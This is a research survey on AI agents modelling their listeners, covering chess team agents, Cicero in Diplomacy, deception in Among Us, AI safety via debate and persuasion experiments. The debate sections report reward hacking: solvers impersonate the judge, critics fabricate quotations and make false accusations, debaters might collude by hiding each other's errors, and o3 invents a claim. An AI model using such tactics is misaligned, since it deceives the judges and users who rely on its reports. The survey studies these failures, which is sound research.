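- In *hand and brain*, the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses a move with a piece of that type.

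They built strong players in three ways. The *tree* agent searches ahead using Maia's judgement of moves and positions. The *expector* predicts what the weaker player will do and picks the option with the highest average chance of winning. In the tag team format, it averages over who might make the next two moves. The *attuned* agent is a copy of Leela trained further on games in which Leela and Maia played as a team.

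Each agent then teamed up with a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1100, against a team of Leela and the same Maia. A win counted as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Strong player | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
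| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag team version) |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three specially designed agents beat Leela's team, although Leela easily beat them at ordinary chess. Being weaker or more like their partner can't alone explain their success, because Maia did badly in the strong player's role. These results are good evidence for premise 2, that training by zero-sum search doesn't supply a model of people. They also show that search itself is not the obstacle, since the tree and expector agents search for winning moves too. Unlike Leela, those agents take account of how the weak player will move.

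The scores exaggerate how much the agents helped their partners, because the agents could also exploit a weak player on the opposing team. To separate the two effects, Hamade and colleagues restricted the expector to using its knowledge of how weak players go wrong for one purpose at a time. In the tag team format, its team scored 62.5% when it could only set traps for the opponents' weak player and 57% when it could only help its own partner.

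The benefits also depended on an accurate model of the partner. When paired with 23 engines that each imitated a particular person, an expector that used the nearest general version of Maia scored a median of 53.3%. When the partner was a weakened Stockfish of about Maia's strength, the expector designed for Maia scored only 44%. Leela would score 50% against itself, so using the wrong model was worse than using none. All the partners were engines, and Hamade and colleagues left experiments with people to future work. A person might find an agent's moves confusing, or learn to work with it over several games.

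### An adviser who may want the player to lose

A partner in these chess formats shares the player's goal. Miller and colleagues consider a player who can't be sure of this. At the start of a game, the player is randomly assigned either the friendly oracle or the hostile one, and knows the odds of each but not which one they have.

Their simplest example replaces chess with $N$ doors, one of which hides a prize. An adviser who knows where the prize is names the right door if friendly and a wrong door if hostile. A player who follows the advice therefore wins with probability $p$, the chance that the adviser is friendly, while a player who ignores it wins with probability $1/N$. With ten doors and a 20% chance of a friendly adviser, following the advice doubles the chance of winning, even though the adviser is probably hostile. For the same reason, a chess player in a hopeless position risks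 little by following advice.

In a more even game, the player can judge the advice before acting on it, and both advisers have to plan for that. The hostile adviser might recommend several strong moves to gain the player's trust, but this could backfire if the player reaches a position good enough to win without help. The friendly adviser has to find moves that are strong and also look strong to the player. It can't prove its intentions by what it says, because a hostile adviser could say the same thing.

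Human-regularised search would not solve this problem, because an adviser can give human-sounding advice without sharing the player's goal. An adviser that weights moves by $\tau(a)\exp(Q(a)/\lambda)$ favours natural-looking moves that help the player. Replacing $Q$ with $-Q$ makes it favour natural-looking moves that hurt the player. In the earlier example, with $\lambda = 2$, the hostile version would recommend the popular but worse action 94% of the time, and people choose that action 90% of the time anyway.

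Miller and colleagues suggest measuring an adviser's influence by having the player commit to a move before seeing the advice, then letting the player choose between that move and the recommended ones. They also propose looking for the level of suspicion at which players should ignore advice altogether. The paper reports no experiment.

### Cicero and the board game Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines cooperation and deception. Seven players each command a European power before the First World War and try to capture territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private, then submit their orders at the same time. A player usually needs allies to make progress, but only one can win outright, so alliances tend to end in betrayal.

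Jacob and colleagues first applied human-regularised search to a version of Diplomacy without messages. Their agent predicted human moves as accurately as an imitation policy did and played much better against earlier agents, but they did not test it with people. Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, combined a similar planner with free conversation in English. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

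Cicero plans its moves before it writes a message. Its planner might decide that France should move a fleet from the Mid-Atlantic to Portugal. A language model then receives the conversation and the planned moves, and writes a message that fits the moves. This makes Cicero less likely to promise one thing while planning another, although a promise can still become false if the plan changes.

The league result does not show how much the conversation contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 180 games among seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Some groups of three used ordinary language, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The most successful kind of communication gained only 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a 95%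 interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. These results may not carry over to games with people, because copies of the same agent may already predict one another well and so have little need to talk.

The researchers therefore also ran 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero took the remaining places. Cicero won 20 of them. It filled 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if all players were equally skilled. It also held more supply centres than people did when playing the same powers.

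Wongkamjan and colleagues measured persuasion by asking people for their planned moves before each round of negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that they had not planned. People and Cicero tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. Cicero's victories therefore seem to have come more from strategy than from persuasion.

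Cicero also appeared to keep its word more often than people did. An automatic detector flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people, but these figures are rough because only about half of the flags were correct. People nevertheless suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Of all the messages people sent, they admitted that 3.7% were lies to Cicero and only 0.6% were lies to one another, partly because they sent Cicero more messages.

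The comparison may underrate Cicero's arguments. The players knew that some opponents were AI agents and became good at identifying them, so they may have rejected suggestions they would have accepted from a person. If so, the listeners' beliefs about the speaker made the same message less persuasive, which is an example of premise 1. A truthful speaker can do little about this by choosing better moves.

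### Winning by deception or by other means

In the game Among Us, most players are crewmates, who complete tasks while hidden impostors try to kill them. The players meet to discuss who the impostors are and vote to eject a suspect. An impostor may keep winning because it lies well, because it is good at avoiding witnesses, or because it happens to face weak opponents.

Mirakhor separated these possibilities with a benchmark called AmongUs-X, in which 21 language models played more than 8,700 games. The agents report their beliefs at fixed points during the meetings, so the benchmark can measure whether an impostor's words changed what the others believed. It also rates the models by their wins against other models.

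The models' crewmate ratings correlated at 0.81 with skill at detecting impostors. Their impostor ratings correlated at only 0.22 with skill at deception and at 0.47 with a measure of survival. With about 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is hard to distinguish from zero or from a moderate correlation, but the ratings are clearly a poor guide to who deceives well. When models played against copies of themselves, all had negative deception scores, yet some won as impostors much more often than others. The listeners were also language models, so the results don't show how well these agents would deceive people.

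Winning is good evidence of communication only when it is hard to win without it. Hanabi nearly meets this condition because players can't see their own cards and depend on their partner's hints. A high score with a stranger suggests that each understood the other, even if the stranger disliked the experience. In Diplomacy and Among Us, strong tactics can make up for weak communication, so researchers can learn more by changing the messages and checking whether the result changes, or by measuring listeners' beliefs directly. When players' interests conflict, even winning through conversation doesn't show that the conversation was useful to the listener. The hard-bargaining bot of Lewis and colleagues got more from each deal it closed, while the people who negotiated with it got fewer points on average.

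## What competing debaters tell a judge

The people who lost points to the hard-bargaining bot were competing against it, but when two AI agents debate in front of a person, the person judges which agent wins. Each agent has to convince the judge and has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If the rival view is right that competition can make agents reveal useful information whatever they care about, it should do so in these debates.

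### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training agents through self-play in a zero-sum debate game. Two agents see a question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true, useful information. After training, people can use the agents' answers without running a debate each time.

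The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, each agent's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. A zero-sum game offers guarantees only to its players, so the judge's protection depends entirely on this claim. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

Irving and colleagues' main example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge has heard nothing about beaches or the Alaskan summer, because the debate followed a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues argue that one line can be enough, because if both agents always make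 the strongest reply they can find, the line they follow is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess a professional's moves in the board game Go can still see who wins.

The example also relies on Alice's knowledge of the listener. Her objection would be worthless to someone with a passport, so she needs to know that this traveller doesn't have one.

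A mathematical example shows more clearly why lying might be hard. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks how many of them are below 500, and her answer commits her to a figure for each half of the range. The two figures must add up to 170, so at least one is wrong, and Bob challenges that half. After repeating this for about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove a general result for judges limited to quick calculations. A single agent can establish the answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Two ideal debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP as well as perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

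Bob succeeds because he can always tell which half is wrong. But in an obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning contains an error that the honest debater can't locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a newer set of rules, the prover-estimator protocol, as having made progress on this problem.

### A judge that sees only a few pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate without language on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judges were neural networks that never saw a whole image. One learned to recognise digits from six lit pixels chosen at random and was right 59.4% of the time. Another, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. Neither judge was trained further during the debates.

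Both players saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. After naming their digits, they took turns revealing one lit pixel at a time until they reached the limit. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose pixels that gave a false impression. A player won if the judge then rated their digit as more likely. The honest player got credit for an image only by beating all nine possible lies.

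The players chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. They ran 10,000 of these trial continuations, or rollouts, for each move and used the judge to score the resulting sets of pixels.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
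| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar doesn't name a digit, it wins if the judge makes any wrong guess, so it can change its story during the game. This makes lying much easier. Making the liar commit to a claim therefore produced a large part of the improvement.

Even then, the liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could show only lit pixels. If players could also have shown dark pixels, an honest player could have refuted a false 8 by revealing one where an 8 would have a stroke.

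The searchers had full access to the judge, so they could work out exactly how it would respond to any set of pixels, which gave each of them a perfect behaviour model of its listener. Because the experiment only tested competition between searchers with such a model, it can't show that competition works without one. A searcher with a poor model of the judge might have revealed pixels that it predicted would be decisive but that had little effect on the judge.

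The comparison with random pixels also does not show whether competition was the best way to inform the judge. Irving and colleagues did not test a cooperative informer, which would choose all six pixels to help the judge find the truth. If the judge had the same two digits to choose between, a perfect informer would do at least as well as the honest debater, because it could choose any set of pixels that a debate might end with and wouldn't have to let a liar choose half of them.

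### One informer or two rivals

A cooperative informer is better only if the judge can rely on its goals. Suppose the judge has a single informer, which is honest with probability $p$. The judge is right with probability $c$ if the informer is honest and $d$ if it lies. In a debate between an honest agent and a liar, the judge is right with probability $v$. The single informer is better on average when

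$$p\,c + (1-p)\,d > v, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{v-d}{c-d}.$$

In the six-pixel debates, $v = 0.889$. If an honest informer would make the judge right 99% of the time and a lying one 5% of the time, the judge should prefer the single informer only if it is more than about 89% likely to be honest. Bringing in an opponent lowers the accuracy of a judge who knows the informer is honest, but greatly raises it for a judge who has no idea whether it is.

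This calculation favors debate by assuming that one player is honest, which the experiment ensured by assigning the roles. In the full proposal, both agents play only to win, and the hope is that honesty will be the best way to do so.

That hope depends on the agents having strictly opposed interests. If one agent's reward is always one minus the other's, no outcome is better for both, so they have nothing to gain from a deal. If the designer instead rewards both agents whenever the judge is happy with both answers, two agents with bad answers could earn the reward by keeping quiet about each other's errors.

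A smaller change can have a similar effect. Suppose Bob has found a real flaw in Alice's answer that is hard to explain. If he doesn't mention it, each of them wins half the time. If he does, he wins 48% of the time, loses 32% of the time, and leaves the judge too confused to decide the remaining 20% of the time. If the agents split the reward when the judge is confused, mentioning the flaw earns Bob an average of $0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58$, so he does it. Now suppose that, to encourage clear discussion, neither agent gets any reward when the judge is confused. Mentioning the flaw then earns Bob only 0.48 on average, less than the 0.50 he gets by staying silent, so he doesn't tell the judge about it.

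Agents with opposed rewards can still make some deals. If they disagree about the facts, each may expect to gain from the same action, as people do when they bet. This is less likely with two copies of the same model, since they will usually have the same beliefs.

### When the truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, ask which questions a zero-sum debate will answer correctly if both agents play as well as possible. They call a debate truth-promoting if best play leads only to accurate answers. In their simplest model, the world consists of many separate features, and each agent answers with a number between 0 and 1. The agents then take turns revealing features until the judge runs out of patience. If $\hat f$ is the judge's final estimate and the answers are $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first agent's payoff is

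$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|,$$

and the second agent's payoff is the negative of this. The rule rewards an agent for being close to what the judge ends up believing, which may be some distance from the truth.

In a simple example, two agents know the positions of ten switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and a judge has time to look at four. If the question is whether the third switch is on, either agent can reveal it, and the true answer wins. If the question is whether an even number of switches are on, seeing four doesn't help the judge, because the other six are equally likely to make the total odd or even. The judge's estimate of the probability that the number is even stays at 0.5. The best answer for both agents is therefore 0.5, which reflects the judge's uncertainty, even though both know whether the true answer is 0 or 1.

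In this model the agents never lie about a feature, because Kovařík and Carey assume that an opponent would point out the lie and the judge would check it. The judge also knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on the evidence, but a human judge may do neither. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion.

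### Debates between language models

Early experiments with language models hid information from the judge so that the debaters would know more. In the set-up Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't seen, and they can show the judge verified quotations from it. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI persuader argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. This sets $p$ to one half in the formula above, which favours debate.

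Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy when the judge could not read the story, and that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. So more of the benefit came from finding evidence for the judge than from the contest between arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains. Debaters can also learn to inform a judge through practice. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points.

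In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two statements about one of these developments. In the basic debate condition, they then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, over three turns of at most 100 words. After reading it, they chose again. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The debaters did not know what their judge believed.

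Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate ($p = 0.028$). With a single persuader it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident, so by the belief measure of usefulness they were probably worse off. The contrast between the two conditions is less certain than it appears, because the debate group started ten points below the other and finished only nine points above it. With fewer than a hundred people in each group, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. Combining the judges' verdicts, with more weight for confident judges, gave a larger improvement, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

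Debate was less reliable with language models as judges. When Carro and colleagues gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges probably knew many of the facts already, so the debaters could tell them little that was new but had many chances to mislead them.

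### A second opinion without a contest

Elasky and colleagues made the comparison fairer to the single persuader by letting it choose which answer to defend. They then added a critic that could agree or disagree with the persuader. The judge could see the whole problem and had to decide whether the proposed answer was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and the judge was always a weaker model than the two speakers.

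The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the speakers and Opus 4.5 as the judge, for example, the critic raised the judge's score by 15.7 points. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The critic didn't help in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic who knows no more than the judge would have little to add.

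Letting the speakers answer each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. The critic in this study could also agree with the first speaker, and both could be right, so the two were not zero-sum opponents. An independent check can therefore help a judge even when the agents aren't competing, because a well-intentioned adviser can still make mistakes that a second one may notice. This weakens the case that debate's benefits come from competition, at least for agents that nobody has trained to win.

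In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment examined how much the competition itself adds, using a search much like the one in the MNIST experiment. For each question, one model wrote 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of each solution. The judge scored every pair. Writing $J(a,c)$ for the judge's score when solution $a$ meets critique $c$, the ideal version of the search picks the solution that achieves

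$$\max_{a}\,\min_{c}\, J(a,c).$$

The researchers varied the amount of search on each side. When they selected programming solutions only for convincing the judge, the chosen solutions won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques had no clear further benefit over using unselected ones. The main tests used only 28 questions and models that didn't reason before writing, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit.

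### What debaters learn about their judge

Stronger evidence for competition comes from training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and its reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

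In the baseline, the solver increasingly learned to fool the judge. Its accuracy peaked early and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak, which was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline. This small difference is based on seven training runs. A model that learned directly from the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate training was also slower, because the learning rate was a quarter as high and only about half of the training went into writing solutions. This may explain some of the delay before accuracy fell, but probably not the higher peak.

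The models learned a lot about the judge's weaknesses. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution in the baseline contained text in which the solver pretended to be the judge or the critic. Debate largely eliminated this trick. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which gives the judge something concrete to check. It also learned to quibble over the wording of the problem, and by the end it rarely conceded, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, the training incentives led it to ignore that instruction.

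Training made the arguments clearer or more exploitative depending on the rules and the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. With a judge that couldn't reason before answering, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made this judge more accurate, even though the replies were often accusations in capital letters.

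Another group trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, and the critics learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotional language. When the critic gave two critiques, it sometimes approved the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solutions still improved, because a correct one remained the solver's best chance of winning. Competition can therefore produce good answers without producing debates that a judge can rely on to decide whether those answers are correct.

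None of these tactics requires a model of what a particular judge believes. Length, capital letters and false accusations work on many problems, and a debater can learn them by repeating whatever has earned a reward. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the debaters' skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than their skill at solving them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific. This supports the rival view's claim that an agent can persuade without modelling the individual, but what these agents learned often didn't help the listener.

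Kenton and colleagues also tested something close to the cooperative informer missing from the MNIST experiment. They rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting or attacking the solution. This critic improved slowly. Another critic, rewarded for saying whether solutions were correct, learned to do so fairly well, so the difficulty seems to lie in convincing the judge. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from. The rewards in these tests aren't comparable with those in the main experiment, so the tests can't show whether an informer or an opponent helps a judge more.

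Only one of these experiments varied what debaters knew about the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models which side they would rather defend on 145 moral and other contested questions. When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own, the models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched without a description. The models evidently used what they knew about the judge to choose a position the judge would like.

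It may not even have helped them win. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views, although the judge in the actual debates was a model instructed to be objective and did not hold the views described. The researchers ran no full debates without the description, and the questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether modeling the judge makes debaters more informative. The 2026 experiment with human judges came closer to allowing such a test. It recorded what each judge believed beforehand and used statements with known answers, but none of the debaters saw those beliefs.

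## Whether persuaders gain from modelling the listener

Moore and colleagues used MindGames, a conversation game in which a persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose a particular policy. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in others it had to find out.

### A game in which telling everything fails

Each game has three proposals, A, B and C, which differ in their effects on three things. In a game about AI policy, these are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each thing, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, while the target starts out knowing only five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each thing, and chooses the proposal that scores highest in total on these preferences.

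Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust, so every increase adds a point and every decrease takes one away. The target knows that C speeds up development. It doesn't know that C also lowers safety, that A speeds up development, or that B raises speed and trust. A, B and C have no other effects, and the target counts any effect it doesn't know about as zero.

| What the target knows | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Choice |
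|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it knew at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A raises speed and C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wants the target to choose A. The target will choose C if the persuader reveals nothing, and B if it reveals everything. The persuader has to reveal the two facts that favour A over C and withhold the two that favour B. Which facts those are depends on the target's values. For example, if the target disliked fast development, learning that A speeds up development would count against A.

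Luck is not much help. If a persuader states $n$ facts picked at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^{n}\left[1-2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{n}+\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^{n}\right].$$

Two of the nine facts favour B, and two of the other seven are necessary. The chance of mentioning both necessary facts and neither of the facts that favour B is highest at six facts, where it reaches 7.5%.

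In the first experiment, 124 people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, tried to persuade a program that Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. The bot answered questions truthfully, gave no information unless asked, accepted every fact it was told and ignored rhetoric. When persuaders could see the bot's knowledge and values, o3 succeeded in 65% of games and people in 22%. When they could not, o3 succeeded in 6%, no better than chance, and people in 29%. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, which introduced the game, had reported the same pattern for o3's predecessor, o1.

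o3 did ask questions in the hidden games, 4.7 on average compared with 6.1 for people. But it also stated 5.3 facts to people's 2.5, often before it knew which ones would help. In one published game, it opened by praising A for speeding up development and raising public trust. Several messages later, it asked about the bot's values and learned that the bot disliked both. It then claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as its other effects, although effects in this game have no sizes. The bot ignored the invention, but a person might have believed it.

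Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning theory of mind. It could work out which facts to reveal once it had the target's beliefs and values, but it didn't plan how to obtain them. They also acknowledge other explanations, including a general weakness in planning over several steps, trouble keeping track of what the bot already knew, and being poorly suited to a partner that never volunteers anything. People also failed in most of their attempts at the game. Much stronger models have come out since o3, so the 6% can't be used to judge current ones.

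### Replacing the bot with people

In the second experiment, people took the target's place. Each received a set of values to act on and earned a dollar whenever they chose the proposal that best fit those values. In the third experiment, targets acted on their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey.

| Target | o3, states hidden | o3, states revealed | People, states hidden | People, states revealed |
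|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When o3 tried to persuade people in assigned roles, it asked an average of fewer than 0.5 questions per game if the target's states were hidden, yet it succeeded in about half of those games. Its lead over human persuaders in those games could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$), but its lead in games where the states were visible probably wasn't ($p = 0.005$).

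People are easier to persuade partly because they volunteer what they know and want, so the persuader doesn't have to ask. But this can't be the main reason, because when Moore and colleagues calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts, o3 would have won only 2% of the hidden games. The persuaders were therefore not using the volunteered information to pick the right facts. Ties may explain part of the difference. When two proposals had equal totals, the bot stuck with its earlier choice, whereas a person could do the persuader a favour with no apparent loss to themselves. In 19% of games the targets chose a better proposal than the bot would have, and they never chose a worse one, so they weren't making careless mistakes.

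Comparing the hidden and revealed games shows how much knowing the listener's mind helps a persuader. Against the bot, this knowledge raised o3's success rate tenfold. With people in assigned roles, the improvement from 51% to 66% was not significant. With people's own values, the increase from 43% to 94% was significant, but not after Moore and colleagues relaxed their rules for excluding games. Human persuaders did not reliably benefit in any of the experiments. Knowing the listener's mind seems to matter most when only the right facts will persuade the listener, and people can be persuaded in other ways.

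The exclusions also weaken the results with people. Moore and colleagues dropped every game in which the target's choice before any conversation was not the best one by the target's values. This removed about half the completed games in the second experiment and 60% in the third, where o3 was left with just 23 hidden and 18 revealed games. The many mismatches show that adding up a person's stated likes and dislikes often failed to predict their choice, so the persuaders who could see those answers had a poor model of their listener.

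### Training a persuader to anticipate objections

A persuader may need training before it can use information about a listener. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) trained small language models to persuade with two aids. The counterclaim predictor is a prompt that makes the persuader list three likely objections to its claim. The attitude predictor is a classifier that uses the conversation so far to estimate, on a five-point scale, how far the listener agrees with each objection. If the persuader is arguing for school uniforms, the classifier might estimate that the listener firmly believes uniforms suppress individuality but is unsure whether they cost families more. Together the two aids form a partial belief model, which covers the listener's opinions but not their goals.

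The listener was another language model, told to start out opposed to the claim. After each exchange it rated its agreement with the claim $Q$ and with the opposite claim, each from 0 to 4. Han and colleagues combined the two ratings into a score between 0 and 1:

$$S = 0.5 + \frac{s(Q) - s(\text{not } Q)}{8}.$$

A listener that agreed with everything scored a neutral 0.5. The main reward for a message that raised the score from $S_0$ to $S_1$ was $(S_1-S_0)/(1-S_0)$, the share of the remaining disagreement that it removed. Moving a listener from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore earned the same reward as moving one from 0.4 to 0.7.

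Han and colleagues compared this method with the same reinforcement learning without the two aids. They tested persuaders built on two base models, with three listeners and three collections of claims. With the aids, the average shift in agreement on a 100-point scale rose from 14.60 to 17.48 points for the persuader built on Qwen2.5 and from 21.76 to 24.35 for the one built on Llama 3.2. The aids made the persuader more effective in 13 of the 18 combinations of persuader, listener and collection, and less effective in the other five.

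All five failures involved listeners that the persuader had not met in training. The aids added about 4.6 points on average with the training listener and 1.8 with the two new ones. The persuader built on Qwen2.5 did worse on all three collections when the listener was a Llama model. Ordinary training had made this persuader less effective with Phi-4, another new listener, and the aids roughly restored it to its starting level. Some of what the persuader learned was specific to its training listener, as also happened with chess partners that trained with a single teammate.

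Further tests with the training listener show that the persuader gained by knowing which objections this listener held, and that a list of possible objections was not enough. A persuader trained with the list but without the estimates of agreement averaged 11.9 points, less than the 14.7 points from ordinary training. Adding the estimates raised the average to 19.2, and replacing them with the listener's actual answers raised it only slightly more, to 19.4. The persuader also needed training to use this information. When Han and colleagues gave the same information to DeepSeek-R1 without further training, its score hardly changed.

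The aids helped more in long conversations. The ordinarily trained persuader repeated itself and stopped making progress after a few turns, while the one with the aids kept gaining and was 10.6 points ahead by the tenth turn. The persuader with the aids also made more concessions, looked for common ground and answered objections before the listener raised them.

These results are the clearest support for premise 3 in the research on persuasion, since the persuader learned a model of its listener and became more effective by acting on it. But none of the listeners in these tests were people. Human readers agreed with the listener's final self-reported opinion in 78% of a sample of conversations, which suggests that the listeners' reports were sensible. This agreement doesn't show that the same arguments would persuade a person, who might raise other objections or lose interest well before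 the tenth turn.

### Personal details and information density

Most research on personalised persuasion of people has used cruder information than estimates of which objections someone holds. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had these details. Without them, its lead was not significant, and the details did not help human opponents. This is limited evidence for personalisation, because a significant lead in one condition but not the other doesn't establish that the details made the difference.

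A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), found that personalisation mattered little. The researchers had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK took part in 91,000 conversations (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025). The study compared larger with smaller models, different instructions, training aimed at persuasiveness, and personalisation. Tailoring messages to people's attitudes and demographics "did not do very much", according to Simon's summary in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Training for persuasion mattered more than model size, and telling a model to pack its messages with facts also worked well.

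The researchers checked more than 466,000 factual claims from the conversations and found that training or instructions that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. One plausible reason is that a model made to produce many facts runs out of solid ones and starts to use doubtful ones.

The experiment measured how much a personal profile adds to a conversation. A person's age or party is a poor guide to which argument would change their mind about a particular policy, and a model without a profile can still respond to the views people reveal as they talk. A persuader that ignored everything the listener said would lose more than the profile added, so the weak effect of personalisation doesn't show that knowing a listener is useless.

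### AI against expert persuaders

If rapid delivery of facts is what persuades people, an AI agent could beat a skilled human persuader without understanding the listener any better. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners across four experiments. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI model.

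The human persuaders included the top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. The table gives the shift each group of persuaders achieved, in points beyond a control group that chatted about a non-political topic. It also gives the AI models' lead over each group of persuaders.

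| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' views | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
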